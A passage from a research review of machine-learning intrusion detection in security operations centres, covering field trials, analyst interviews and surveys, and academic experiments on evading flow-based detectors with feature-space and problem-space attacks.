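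After more thorough tuning, DeepCASE generally found more of the attack alerts and passed fewer irrelevant alerts to analysts. Teuwen and colleagues attribute this mainly to the more even balance between attack alerts and other alerts. In their statistical model, this balance had more than 20 times as much effect as the variety of alert sequences, the only other factor with a clear effect. They could not fully separate its effect from that of a related factor, the balance between different types of alert.

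Tuning alone, without DeepCASE, removed 99.6% of the irrelevant alerts, which would reduce 24.5 million to about 98,000, or some 2,600 a day. A SOC that has not tuned its rules can therefore gain a lot by doing so before it buys or builds a model. But a disabled rule may be the only one that would have detected a future attack.

All the attack alerts fell in the test period, so Teuwen and colleagues copied some of them into the training data to give DeepCASE attacks to learn from. Because this leakage affected every version, comparing the versions is still reasonable, but the scores are too high to show how well DeepCASE would work in practice.

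New rules could also limit a system like DeepCASE, which would not classify any sequence containing an unfamiliar alert type. In an evaluation stream described in *STRAL* (2026), a study of alert screening, 392 of 695 rule identifiers did not occur in the data used to fit the models, although these rules may be rare and account for few of the alerts.

### IXP Scrubber at five internet exchanges

Some learned detectors analyse traffic from working networks. *IXP Scrubber* (Wichtlhuber, Strehle and colleagues, 2022) describes one built for internet exchanges, where many networks pass traffic to one another. The detector searches sampled flow records for distributed denial-of-service floods. Most of the team worked for DE-CIX, an exchange operator, and the data came from five exchanges in Europe and the United States, all run by one operator.

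The system gets its labels from blackholing, a routine defence in which the operator of a network under attack asks neighbouring networks to drop all traffic to the targeted address. Some networks keep sending that traffic, so the exchange can still record it. The labels are imperfect because a targeted address also receives legitimate traffic, and up to 12.5% of the blackholed sample may have been benign.

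IXP Scrubber first searches for combinations of header fields that often occur in blackholed traffic, such as a particular protocol and source port. In one run, the search produced 7,859 rules, which the software reduced to 367 that a network operator could accept or reject. A classifier then judges all the traffic that an address receives in one minute. It does not use port numbers and addresses directly. The software replaces each value *x* with its weight of evidence:

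ln(P(*x* | blackholed) / P(*x* | not blackholed)).

For example, if a port accounted for 40% of blackholed flows and 2% of other flows, its weight would be ln 20, or about 3.

The best model, XGBoost, had a recall of 98.8% and a false-positive rate of 1.2% on a random split of the data. The test data contained roughly equal amounts of blackholed and other traffic. If one in 1,000 one-minute records were an attack, the base-rate formula shows that precision at these rates would be below 8%. The random split also risks the data leakage described earlier.

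A second test avoided that problem. The operator had paid DDoS-for-hire services to attack machines of its own, and Wichtlhuber and colleagues applied the trained models to recordings of those attacks. They scored models with a version of F1 that gives more weight to precision:

| Model | Random split | Purchased attacks |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.989 | 0.961 |
| Linear support vector machine | 0.978 | 0.963 |
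| Decision tree | 0.965 | 0.954 |
| Neural network | 0.985 | 0.631 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.978 | 0.425 |

The results on the random split did not indicate that two of the models would do so badly. The mined rules alone scored 0.917 on the purchased attacks, so most of the performance did not require a classifier.

Models trained on a single day's data soon became outdated. When Wichtlhuber and colleagues retrained XGBoost every day on the previous month's data, its daily score at two exchanges never fell below 0.95. Daily retraining is practical here because blackholing keeps supplying new labels without extra work. For other intrusions, staff would have to investigate and label the traffic themselves.

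Moving a complete model to another exchange could seriously reduce its score, partly because the machines sending attack traffic were almost entirely different at each exchange. The classifier worked much better when each exchange calculated its own weights of evidence and took only the rest of the model from another exchange. Scores then generally exceeded 0.98, except between very small exchanges. These results are far better than those from the cross-network tests described earlier, but all five exchanges collected data in the same way and looked for the same kind of attack.

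The prototype ran at all five exchanges without blocking anything, so the trial could not show how much legitimate traffic customers would lose. In a small study, two network operators and three of the researchers reviewed 38 rules in less than seven minutes on average. Their choices would have dropped 77% of the attack traffic and 0.4% of the benign traffic.

In *Xatu*, Xu, Ramanathan and colleagues (2022) tested another flood detector on traffic from a large internet provider. They calculated that it would help the provider's commercial defence remove up to 44.1% more anomalous traffic and shorten the median detection delay by 9.5 minutes. They used the commercial defence's alerts as labels, so the test provides little evidence about attacks that the defence missed completely.

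### The US Navy's tests of commercial products

The US Navy has compared commercial products in a series of prize competitions called AI ATAC. Oak Ridge National Laboratory ran the tests on an isolated network. The first competition was about malicious files, and *AI ATAC 1* (2023) covers six detectors for individual machines and one for networks. The second competition was about network intrusion detection.

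*Assembling a Cyber Range to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning* (Nichols, Spakes and colleagues, 2022) describes the design of that competition. About a dozen products received copies of the same packets. The laboratory mixed its attacks into real background traffic averaging 1.25 Gbit/s and gave the products several weeks to learn what was normal. Professional testers and automated tools carried out the attacks, some of which were new to the products.

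The laboratory also tried to prevent products from identifying the targets by their unusual behaviour. It created about 400 machines that exchanged email, visited websites and had addresses scattered among those in the background traffic. CIC-IDS2017 lacked such precautions, so a model could use the TTL field to recognise attacks.

The competition's public results are much less informative than its design. The US Navy awarded $500,000 to FireEye, whose product had the lowest estimated cost to an organisation. The estimate combined the share of each attack that a product detected, the delay in detection, the numbers of true and false alerts, and the costs of labour and computing. The announcement gives no detection or false-alarm rates, so readers can't tell whether FireEye's product caught nearly everything or just missed somewhat less than its competitors.

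*Beyond the Hype*, an evaluation of commercial malware detectors, tested four products on 3,536 files, 72% of them malicious. Precision was nearly perfect, which is easier to achieve when most files are malicious, but 37% of the malware went undetected. The two products that inspected network traffic did poorly on files sent by means other than web or email. The tests measured whether products recognise malicious files, which is only one part of detecting an intrusion.

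### Hopper and login paths at Dropbox

*Hopper*, the lateral movement detector introduced earlier, uses login logs from the online storage company Dropbox. It is based on the premise that an intruder usually starts on a machine without access to the valuable data, and so must obtain someone else's credentials to reach a machine that the first victim could not. Hopper looks for login paths that show both the change of credentials and the new access.

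An ordinary login record shows only one step. Suppose Alice logs in from her laptop to server X, and someone then logs in from X to server Y as Bob. Hopper infers who made the second login. If only Alice was active on X, it joins the two logins into one path and treats her as having switched to Bob's account. It then checks whether Alice normally has access to Y. If both Alice and Bob were active on X, the path is ambiguous, and Hopper raises an alert only if the path is unusual enough compared with past logins.

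Filtering removes most of the data before this analysis begins. Windows records many events as logins even when nobody gains control of a machine, such as when a computer sends a print job. Removing these events reduced 784 million records to 19.5 million. Hopper then generated a list of about 30 routine automated connections, which Dropbox's security team approved. Removing those connections left 3.5 million records.

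Hopper's roughly nine false alerts a day therefore amount to about one for every 860 cleaned records, compared with one for every 190,000 raw records. The cleaning matters as much as the scoring, because a company that could not identify its automated logins as reliably would probably get many more alerts.

Hopper detected 309 of 327 attacks, but 326 were simulations that the researchers had added to old logs, and the other was an exercise by professional testers. The simulations covered a wide range of known methods, from ransomware to quiet theft by a single intruder. They show that Hopper can find attacks that fit its assumptions, but not what share of real intrusions would fit. An intrusion through an administrator's account might not, because the intruder may already have all the access they need. Hopper also requires each movement to leave a login record, and its developers excluded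 malware that spreads by itself.

### From 250 billion log events to a few tickets at Google

*Democratizing ML for Enterprise Security* (Momeni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Google runs on tens of thousands of machines. The system reads operating-system audit logs, which record activity such as the commands a machine executes, not network traffic.

One of its tasks is to find reverse shells, commands that connect a victim's machine to an attacker's and let the attacker control it. An administrator may use a nearly identical, harmless command to check whether a network port is open. A rule broad enough to catch the variations that a narrow rule misses produces far too many alerts.

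The system therefore combines a deliberately broad rule with a small classifier, which scores the commands that match. Another program merges duplicates and opens a ticket for an analyst. The average daily volumes for three of its tasks are:

| Stage | Reverse shells | Hacking tools | Misuse of built-in programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log events | 250 billion | 250 billion | 6 billion |
| After the broad rule | 70,000 | 500 | 2,000 |
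| After the classifier | 5 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Tickets | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.15 |

The three tasks together produce less than one ticket a day. For reverse shells, the rule keeps about one event in 3.6 million, and the classifier then keeps one in 14,000. Staff choose how many tickets they want, and the software sets the threshold to match, so the low volume alone does not show that the classifier is accurate.

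The classifier relies on how often short sequences of words and symbols occur, and it did as well as more complex language-based models. A large language model generated the classifier's initial training data, 10,000 malicious and 10,000 harmless examples for each task, in about 20 minutes. For reverse shells, a classifier trained on these examples had an F1 of 0.95, compared with 0.88 for one trained on examples that an expert had spent several days collecting.

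Analysts' decisions on tickets become new training data. Momeni and colleagues used a year of commands from Google's logs to compare a model they never updated with one they retrained every day. The fixed model found 43 reverse shells and raised 107 false alerts, a precision of 29%. The retrained model found the same 43 and ten more, with 30 false alerts, a precision of 64%.

Precision in live use also generally improved between September 2023 and May 2025. Google calculates it from the latest 100 tickets for each task. At 0.48 tickets a day, 100 tickets take about seven months to accumulate, so a sudden decline would show up slowly.

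Recall is much harder to judge. Analysts do not investigate the billions of events that the system discards, and the test labels came from past tickets. An attack that never led to a ticket would be missing from both the investigated events and the test labels. It is also unclear how many of the detected reverse shells came from intruders. One example in the paper contains the words "test-reverse-shell", so some may have been planned exercises.

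### Common features and missing evidence

The trials differ in what the systems analyse and in how the researchers knew which items were attacks:

| System or test | Input | Attacks used to test it | Stage of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| IXP Scrubber | sampled flow records | blackholed traffic, purchased floods | live prototype without blocking |
| Second AI ATAC test | full network packets | staged attacks | isolated test network |
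| Hopper | login logs | 326 simulations, one exercise | past data |
| Google's system | operating-system logs | past tickets | live, with tickets for analysts |
| DeepCASE retest | alerts from rules | ten replayed attacks | past data |

IXP Scrubber, Hopper and Google's system each look for a particular kind of attack or divide the work into narrow tasks, as Sommer and Paxson advised. All three also rely on people's knowledge of the network. Operators approve IXP Scrubber's rules, security staff reviewed the logins that Hopper ignores, and Google retrains its classifier on analysts' decisions. Hopper and Google's system let the SOC decide how many alerts it can handle.

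These features probably help, but the trials do not prove it. Companies have little reason to publish failed projects, and those detectors may also have had narrow tasks and helpful analysts. Employees of the companies involved co-wrote all three papers, and outsiders cannot rerun the tests because the data is private. Google does not identify two of the tasks in its live results.

A single site can also be unusual in ways that affect the results. The supercomputing centre's open network attracts a great deal of scanning. Dropbox keeps its customers' data on separate infrastructure that Hopper did not monitor. Google has engineers and computing resources that most SOCs lack, even if its classifier needs few resources to run. Yang and colleagues say they do not expect their results to hold for every SOC.

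The largest gap in the evidence is how many attacks detectors miss. The supercomputing centre could identify four missed attacks because it had investigated its successful intrusions and compared the reports with its alerts. None of the trials of learned systems includes a similar count for real intrusions, or the number of them that the site's existing rules would have caught. Most sites would need years to collect that evidence, since even the supercomputing centre had only 11 successful attacks in four years.

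## Interviews, surveys and experiments with security analysts

Trials in working networks show how a few detectors performed, but not why most SOCs still depend on rules. Researchers have asked SOC staff why, and in a few studies they also watched analysts use a learned detector or measured the analysts' decisions.

### What analysts call a false positive

For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 SOC practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven SOCs, most of them in the UK. In the survey, 14 agreed that their tools frequently produce false positives and two disagreed. Respondents were almost evenly split on whether current intrusion detectors are inadequate at detecting attacks.

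The title comes from a lead analyst who said that 99% of the team's alarms were false positives, "but we still have to look at them". An interviewee at another SOC said that most alarms there were benign triggers. For example, a rule that looks for vulnerable versions of Java fires constantly at companies that knowingly keep old versions. Alahmadi and colleagues conclude that most of the 99% are benign triggers, but the figure and the explanation came from different SOCs, and both were impressions. Researchers did count alerts at the supercomputing centre described earlier, and found that at least 48.9% were benign triggers.

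A more accurate model does not necessarily remove benign triggers. One team investigated a surge of network control messages that turned out to come from a newly installed security tool. Nobody had told the SOC about the tool, and the networking staff at the next desk did not know about it. Another analyst was surprised when traffic stopped on Fridays at a customer with a different working week. A detector could learn the Friday pattern from local traffic, but it could not learn from that traffic that a colleague had just installed a new tool.

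Only two of the 20 survey respondents used tools based on machine learning. Interviewees' reasons for the low uptake included doubts about commercial products, a lack of past data for training and the absence of a body that could certify models for government networks. One interviewee also expected many false alarms because people do not do the same things every day.

### How rule writers judge a rule

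For *Alert Alchemy*, Vermeer, Kadenko and colleagues (2023) interviewed 17 professionals at nine organisations who write or manage detection rules. All 17 judged a rule by how many alerts it raises, and 16 by its false positives. Only three named missed attacks as a main concern. One of the three worked in incident response and so had to deal with the consequences.

Missed attacks are also hard to observe. One company tests new rules on traffic from some of its largest customers and treats a rule that raises no alerts as a good one. The test shows that the rule will not flood the SOC with alerts, but not that it would detect the attack. The company's systems were once overwhelmed when a supplier added a rule that treated all use of an outdated file-sharing protocol as malicious, because many customers still used the protocol. For a severe threat, though, one interviewee would accept a rule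 even if about half its alerts were false.

These priorities differ from those of researchers who compare detectors mainly by recall. At one organisation, analysts could process about 300 alerts a day and already received about that many. A new detector's alerts would have to replace some of the existing ones or justify hiring more staff, even if the detector caught attacks that the rules missed.

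Vermeer and colleagues report that none of their 17 interviewees named replacing rules with machine learning as an important improvement, though one senior analyst wanted the field to move towards behaviour, statistical models and eventually AI. The most common request was for better documentation of rules, which six people made. The sample is probably biased towards rules, since the researchers chose people who work with them. Seven of the interviewees also came from one company.

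### Learned models beside rules

Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues, in *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*, interviewed 18 practitioners about security tools in general, including malware detectors. Fourteen had used or designed machine-learning tools, and ten of them combined these with rules. One researcher estimated that rules can handle over 90% of detections, leaving the subtler patterns to models. Only two of the 18 were security analysts by job title, while seven were managers.

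Participants named false alarms as a major drawback of learned tools. A manager said customers immediately throw out a product if its false-positive rate annoys them. Missed attacks were less likely to make customers abandon a tool, because every tool misses some attacks and another tool might catch them. But an earlier interview study by Kokulu and colleagues found that SOC staff did not consider false positives a major problem. Part of the disagreement may be about whether "false positive" includes benign triggers.

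Rules had drawbacks too. When a complicated rule fires, analysts sometimes have to find its author and ask what it means. The same manager estimated that even rules written by his best staff last only 30 to 90 days, compared with three to six months for a model. But an engineer can correct a rule by adding a condition, while correcting a model requires new examples and retraining. Only four participants considered resistance to deliberate attacks on the detector important when choosing a tool.

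### Reasons that an analyst can check

An analyst who wrongly dismisses an alert may leave an intruder in the network, so analysts need a way to check whether an alert is right. One of Alahmadi and colleagues' interviewees described a rule for detecting database attacks that fired whenever a furniture seller sold a "drop table", because the phrase is also a database command that deletes a table. Anyone who could read the packet would see the mistake at once. Analysts get no such clue from an anomaly score alone, or from commercial products that keep their rules secret.

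Explanation methods try to fill this gap. Mink and colleagues described four kinds to their participants, and most expected each to help:

| Explanation | Example | Expected it to help |
|---|---|---|
| Important features | The file contacted a known malware server | 15 of 18 |
| Confidence | The model is 90% sure | 14 of 18 |
| Similar cases | The file resembles three known malware files | 16 of 18 |
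| History | The file appeared in earlier attacks | 16 of 18 |

Participants wanted explanations both to check whether the model works properly and to understand the event. Most existing methods help with the first. Trustee, for instance, can show a developer that a detector relies on a shortcut, but an analyst still has to find out whether a particular alert is an attack. Confidence scores do not describe the event, and one participant said a result with 72% confidence makes security staff nervous.

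Husák and colleagues recommend going back to the raw traffic and other logs instead of relying on explanation software. Suppose a classifier flags a flow as password guessing, and the explanation lists its short duration, small packets and regular timing. A backup program retrying an expired password could have the same features. An analyst would get more use from knowing that one address had opened 400 connections to the login service in ten minutes, because they could then identify the machine and check the login records.

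Some of Mink and colleagues' participants worried that a wrong explanation could lead an analyst to dismiss a real attack. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) compared ways of presenting explanations in AI assistants for security work and found that the style affected trust, workload and the accuracy of decisions. It recommends designs that encourage doubt when the evidence is weak.

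### Two learned tools in a US Navy trial

Oesch, Bridges and colleagues (2020), in *An Assessment of the Usability of Machine Learning Based Tools*, watched six US Navy analysts use two machine learning tools on a simulated network of about 1,000 addresses. One, an unnamed commercial product, scans files crossing the network for malware. The other, Situ, gives network flows an anomaly score. The US Navy sponsored the trial, and several of the researchers had helped develop Situ.

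For each tool, the researchers staged a 75-minute intrusion that included a port scan, lateral movement and data theft. Analysts thought aloud and noted what they found. On average, 57% of an analyst's conclusions about malicious activity were wrong with Situ, and 28% were wrong with the malware detector.

Situ's scores were harder to interpret because an unusual flow may be harmless. The researchers had explained the scores beforehand, but only one analyst later claimed to understand how Situ calculated them. Another dismissed high-scoring flows if they carried little data, although a small flow can be part of an attack. The malware detector always reported 100% confidence, which made one analyst distrust it.

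Situ scored 65 and the malware detector 57 on a standard usability scale where 68 is average. But nearly all the analysts' comments about whether they would use the tools at work were positive, so enthusiasm in an interview is weak evidence that someone can use a tool well. Six analysts are too few to estimate error rates for analysts in general, and these six had only just learned to use both tools.

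### Decisions at two false-alarm rates

Axelsson had found no experiments on how many false alarms security staff will tolerate. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) tested a related question with 52 people at a US university, recruited from computing mailing lists, the IT security office and security courses. Participants reviewed alarms about "impossible travel", such as logins from Seattle and Moscow less than two hours apart, and decided which to pass to a senior analyst. Half the alarms were false for one group and 86% for the other.

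| | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| True and false alarms shown | 25 and 25 | 7 and 43 |
| True alarms passed on (median) | 83% | 86% |
| Precision of the alarms passed on (median) | 80% | 33% |
| Correct decisions (mean) | 75% | 76% |
| Total time (median) | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

The rarity of true alarms can explain the drop in precision, which need not mean worse judgement. The published averages imply that the first group escalated about 28% of false alarms and the second about 23%. If the second group had made errors at the same rates as the first, its precision would have been about 31%, close to the observed median.

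The second group did take 40% longer. Its members may have found true alarms harder to recognise because they saw so few, or false alarms may take longer to judge. The difference in recall was not statistically significant, but with only seven true alarms per person in the second group, the experiment could have missed a real decline.

Each session lasted about an hour, and participants never learned which decisions were right, so the experiment could not measure how trust declines over months. Participants also spent only 16 to 21 seconds on each alarm on average, whereas a survey by Prophet Security, which sells AI for investigating alarms, reports a median of about 45 minutes for a thorough investigation (*State of AI in the SOC 2026*, 2026).

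### Fitting research detectors into a SOC

Husák and colleagues consulted experts informally about practical obstacles. They recommend standard flow records as input because an organisation can use its existing monitoring equipment to produce them. Some research models need extra features, such as the number of connections from the same source. Software that computes these features fast enough for a busy link may take months to develop.

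SOC staff also need to adjust a detector after installation. With a rule-based detector, they can switch off one noisy rule and leave the rest running. A single model trained on many attacks may not allow this. Husák and colleagues therefore suggest training a separate model for each type of attack, although this requires more computation. They also mention having AI write rules for existing detectors.

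Dietz, Mühlhauser and colleagues (2024), in *The Missing Link in Network Intrusion Detection*, looked for such obstacles in 166 research papers. They first created six fictional users, including a support worker and a compliance officer, based partly on interviews about a monitoring company's German customers. Two researchers then checked each paper against these users' likely needs. They found that:

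- 57% of the papers gave no false-positive rate, and another 30% had a rate above 1%;
- 60% needed data that would be difficult to collect in practice, often because standard flow records did not contain it;
- 78% did not make clear what the model's decisions meant;
- 95% lacked important features for users, such as a graphical interface.

Some of the criteria are debatable. Dietz and colleagues call their 1% limit arbitrary, and the base-rate calculation shows that it is generous for a busy network. They also count more than about seven features as a possible obstacle to understanding, and most detectors in this field use more than that. The review documents what research papers leave out, but it does not show whether SOCs would adopt the detectors if papers included the missing information.

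### Industry surveys from 2025 and 2026

Recent industry surveys have larger samples but cover AI tools of all kinds. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) reports that 79% of respondents use AI or machine learning, while 36% have built it into a defined SOC workflow. Dataminr, a company that sells threat information, sponsored the survey. According to the SANS Institute, the training company that ran it, 86 of the 444 respondents were SOC analysts. The 79% cannot be compared directly with the two in 20 whom Alahmadi and colleagues found, because the questions and samples differ.

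In Dropzone AI's *SANS 2025 AI Survey Report* (2025), 66% of respondents said that AI tools generate too many false alarms. In Swimlane's *A SOC Leader's Guide to the 2026 SANS AI Survey*, 63% saw real shortcomings in AI's ability to detect or respond to threats. Both companies sell AI products to SOCs and can use such complaints to promote their own alternatives. Bromiley, who wrote the 2026 report, works for Prophet Security, which also sells AI products to SOCs (*2026 SANS AI Survey Insights*, 2026).

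Executives and analysts can give different answers. In a survey by the security company Exabeam, reported in Digitalisation World's *Exabeam research uncovers AI disconnect between security leaders and practitioners*, 71% of executives but only 22% of analysts said that AI had significantly improved productivity. Respondents may also overestimate how well they understand their tools. Darktrace, which sells learned network detection, found in its survey *Cybersecurity Operations* that 89% of security professionals believed they had good visibility into the reasoning behind their AI tools' outputs. In the Navy trial, however, most analysts could not explain the scores they were shown.

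People's accounts of their work may differ from what they do in other ways too. The lead analyst quoted by Alahmadi and colleagues said the team had to look at every alarm, but Fuchs (2026), in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs*, writes that many organisations never investigate nearly half of their alarms. Direct records of analysts' work can help resolve such differences. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), researchers working inside a SOC let analysts use an AI assistant on real alerts for four months. They logged every exchange and kept the tickets, which show whether analysts used the assistant's results. These records do not rely on memory, although analysts who know about the logging may work more carefully than usual.

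## Evasion experiments that alter flow records

In evasion, an attacker changes an attack so that a detector classifies it as benign. Few of the practitioners Mink and colleagues interviewed treated evasion as a priority, but researchers have tested it in many experiments. Most of these use feature-space attacks, in which the experimenter edits the numbers a model receives without producing any traffic. These tests are easy to run on public datasets, but an edited record may describe traffic that nobody could send.

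### The attacker's knowledge and access

The usual goal is to make malicious flows pass as benign while the attack still works. How well an attacker can do this depends on what they know and can observe. Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, describe an attacker by five properties:

- access to the training data (none, read or write);
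- knowledge of the features (none, partial or full);
- knowledge of the trained model (none, partial or full);
- the ability to submit traffic and see the detector's output (absent, limited or unlimited);
- the point of interference, which is either the traffic itself or the features computed from it.

A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, a grey-box attacker knows part of it, and a black-box attacker knows nothing about its internals but can often see its output. With that output, the attacker can keep changing an attack until the detector no longer flags it. The attacker can also train a substitute, or surrogate, model and find changes that fool it, which often fool the real detector too.

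Zaro's tests show how much access matters. At the largest budget, which allowed a typical feature to change by a factor of about five, two neural networks still detected these shares of attack flows:

| Attacker's method | 1D-CNN | FT-Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Random changes | 96.7% | 98.8% |
| Changes designed on a surrogate | 75.8% | 97.4% |
| Full knowledge of the model | 22.0% | 82.4% |
| Repeated queries for the model's score | 18.7% | 66.7% |

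The query test used a smaller sample with a different mix of attacks, so the table does not prove that queries are more useful than full knowledge. In tests on industrial traffic, Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi (*Out of Sync, Out of Sight*, 2026) also found that queries help. An attacker who queried the detector many times evaded it more often than one who made no queries and only shifted packet timing. The timing shifts worked only on flows with enough packets.

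Outsiders rarely have such access. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2023) points out that a detector's output goes to security staff, not to the sender of the traffic. An intruder who could read it would already control part of the defence and would hardly need a sophisticated evasion method. Even a black-box attacker has to know roughly which features the detector uses.

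Debicha, Kenaza and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation*, reply that an outsider can guess common features, such as duration and packet counts, and train a surrogate on a similar network. Automatic blocking can also reveal the detector's decisions. At the supercomputing centre described earlier, for example, a blocked sender could infer that something had raised an alert.

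### Gradient attacks and query-based search

A neural network's output usually changes smoothly as its inputs change, so an attacker with full knowledge can calculate which direction to move each feature. The simplest method is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

*x*′ = *x* + ε · sign(∇ₓ*L*(*x*, *y*))

Here *x* is the list of features, *y* is the true label and *L* is the loss, a number that is high when the model's answer is wrong. The gradient ∇ₓ*L* gives how fast the loss rises as each feature increases. The sign function keeps only the direction, +1 or −1, and the budget ε sets how far each feature moves. For example, a flow with two scaled features (0.4, 0.7) and gradient (2.5, −0.3) becomes (0.5, 0.6) when ε is 0.1.

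Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each one. If a step moves a feature more than ε from its original value, PGD moves it back to the limit. PGD is usually stronger than FGSM. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Raj, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports attacks on a neural network that was 99.1% accurate on unaltered traffic. With the same small budget, FGSM reduced its accuracy to 95.5% and 40 steps of PGD reduced it to 85.4%.

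Neither method applies directly to a tree ensemble. Suppose a tree tests whether the mean gap between packets is below 30 ms. Raising the gap from 25 to 26 ms keeps the flow on the same branch, while raising it from 29.9 to 30.1 ms sends it down another. The score therefore stays flat almost everywhere and jumps at the thresholds, so the gradient is zero or undefined. Researchers often calculate the changes on a neural network instead, then test the altered records on the trees.

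Query-based search needs no gradient. The software changes one feature of the flow, gets a new score from the model and keeps the change if the score is more benign. It then moves on to the next feature.

Such a search can miss combinations that would work, so Zaro also used an exact solver, which needs full knowledge of the trees. At a budget that allowed a typical feature to roughly double, the solver proved that at least 99.8% of the attack flows tested against the random forest could not be hidden by any permitted combination of changes. For XGBoost, the figure was practically 100%.

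### Features that constrain one another

Debicha and colleagues sort flow features by how much control an attacker has over them. The attacker can directly change the flow's duration and the number of packets and bytes sent, which also changes totals and rates. The attacker cannot directly set how many packets and bytes the victim sends back.

The five-packet flow from earlier in the report shows how features depend on one another. Suppose the client is an attacker who sends one more 60-byte packet within the same 100 ms:

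| Feature | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Packets sent by the client | 3 | 4 |
| Bytes sent by the client | 620 | 680 |
| Mean size of the client's packets | 207 bytes | 170 bytes |
| Total packets | 5 | 6 |
| Total bytes | 2,080 | 2,140 |
| Packets per second | 50 | 60 |

The server may also reply to the extra packet, which would change the server's totals. A feature-space test, however, can raise the client's packet count to four and leave every other feature unchanged. The record then has four packets with a mean size of 207 bytes but a total of 620 bytes, which is impossible.

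Zaro measured how often attacks produce impossible flow records. He let the attacker change 42 of the 82 features, but not the server's replies, TCP flags, protocol fields or initial TCP window sizes. He then checked eight arithmetic relationships, such as whether bytes per second equals total bytes divided by duration. All the original flows satisfied them, but on average between 74% and 93% of the altered flows broke a given relationship, depending on the attack and budget. Detection rates barely changed when he recalculated the dependent features after every step, so the impossible records had not distorted the result here. However, a flow that satisfies all eight relationships may still not match any possible sequence of packets.

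### Side effects of real changes

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, set out what evasion requires when the attacker has to change a real object instead of a list of numbers. They tested their ideas on Android malware, but the same four constraints apply to traffic:

- **Available changes.** An attacker can send extra packets but cannot delete the server's replies.
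- **Preserved function.** A password-guessing attack still has to submit passwords.
- **Plausibility.** The altered traffic should look ordinary to an analyst who inspects it.
- **Robustness to preprocessing.** The changes must survive any processing before the model, such as a filter that discards malformed packets.

Meeting these constraints usually changes more than the attacker intended. If δ is the intended change to the features and η is the sum of the side effects, the detector receives *x* + δ + η. In the example above, δ is the extra packet, and η includes the new byte count, mean size and rate. Because η does not follow the gradient, it may help the attacker or cancel the benefit of δ.

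Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a successful feature-space attack is necessary for a successful real attack, but not sufficient. If no edited record within realistic limits evades the detector, no real traffic within those limits will either. But an edited record that evades the detector may not correspond to any working attack, so a high evasion rate in feature space can greatly overstate the danger. Evasion in feature space would be sufficient if the attacker could set every feature freely, as with the pixels of an image.

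Feature-space tests can also understate the danger. Their small limits on changes come from image research, where people should not notice the alteration. Nobody inspects flow records that way, and an attacker may be willing to make a scan last ten times as long. Evasion can also succeed despite side effects. Pierazzi and colleagues automatically produced thousands of altered malicious Android apps that evaded a leading classifier and a hardened version of it, taking a few minutes per app on average.

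### A language model and XGBoost in three tests

In September 2026, Atif and Ali compared XGBoost with RoBERTa, a language model they had fine-tuned, on familiar traffic, traffic from another network and altered attacks. They used versions of UNSW-NB15 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018 that define flow features the same way, and sampled 50,000 attack flows and 50,000 benign flows from each.

For the evasion test, they moved each attack flow part of the way towards the average benign flow:

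*x*′ = (1 − ε)*x* + εμ

Here μ is the average of the benign training flows, and ε is the fraction of the distance covered, not the budget as in FGSM. The experiment changed 23 of the 29 features, kept packet and byte counts as non-negative whole numbers, and left categorical features such as the protocol unchanged. The test set also contained 15,000 unaltered benign flows, so a model could not score well by flagging everything.

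| Test | XGBoost: F1 | XGBoost: false-positive rate | RoBERTa: F1 | RoBERTa: false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same network (UNSW-NB15) | 0.997 | 0.6% | 0.994 | 0.8% |
| Trained on UNSW-NB15, tested on 2018 | 0.812 | 27% | 0.658 | 78% |
| Trained on 2018, tested on UNSW-NB15 | 0.073 | 3% | 0.060 | 2% |
| Attacks moved 20% towards benign | 0.619 | 0.6% | 0.968 | 0.8% |
| Attacks moved 50% | 0.772 | 0.6% | 0.945 | 0.8% |
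| Attacks moved 70% | 0.655 | 0.6% | 0.925 | 0.8% |

(The false-positive rates in the third row are calculated from the published recall and balanced accuracy.)

Atif and Ali conclude that the better choice depends on whether an operator is more worried about unfamiliar networks or adaptive attackers. Neither model transferred well between networks, though. On the 2018 network, RoBERTa's F1 was slightly below the 0.667 that a program would get by flagging every flow. In the other direction, both models missed more than 95% of attack flows.

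XGBoost's advantage on the 2018 network may also be partly due to the choice of features. Atif and Ali compared three feature sets by training XGBoost on UNSW-NB15 and testing it on the 2018 data. The three sets gave F1 scores of 0.049, 0.028 and 0.812 on the 2018 data, although all three gave about 0.997 on the original network. Atif and Ali used the third set for the whole comparison, so they chose the features using XGBoost's results on the test network.

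RoBERTa did better in the evasion test, still catching about 94% of attack flows at 20%, while XGBoost caught 45%. However, the attack changes every flow in the same fixed way and is not tailored to either model. An attacker who designed changes for RoBERTa might evade it much more often.

The average benign flow is also an odd target, because an average of web visits, file transfers and name lookups may resemble none of them. When Atif and Ali altered the attack flows to match this average, RoBERTa still classified them as attacks. They draw no conclusion from this, since the altered flows had all become practically identical, but RoBERTa may have classified them as attacks partly because the altered records were unusual.

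RoBERTa's scores come from a single training run, and Atif and Ali used some of the test flows to select the final version of the model. RoBERTa was also about 5,800 times slower than XGBoost, processing hundreds of flows per second while XGBoost processed about a million.

### Why tree ensembles look robust in some tests and fragile in others

Zaro's trees withstood nearly every change, whereas Atif and Ali's XGBoost missed more than half of the altered attacks. In a third test, by Raj and colleagues, a random forest failed almost completely at the smallest budget. The experiments differ in several ways:

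| | Zaro | Raj and colleagues | Atif and Ali |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree model | random forest, XGBoost | random forest | XGBoost |
| Size of change | a factor of about two for a typical feature | 0.01 standard deviations per feature | 20% of the way to the benign average |
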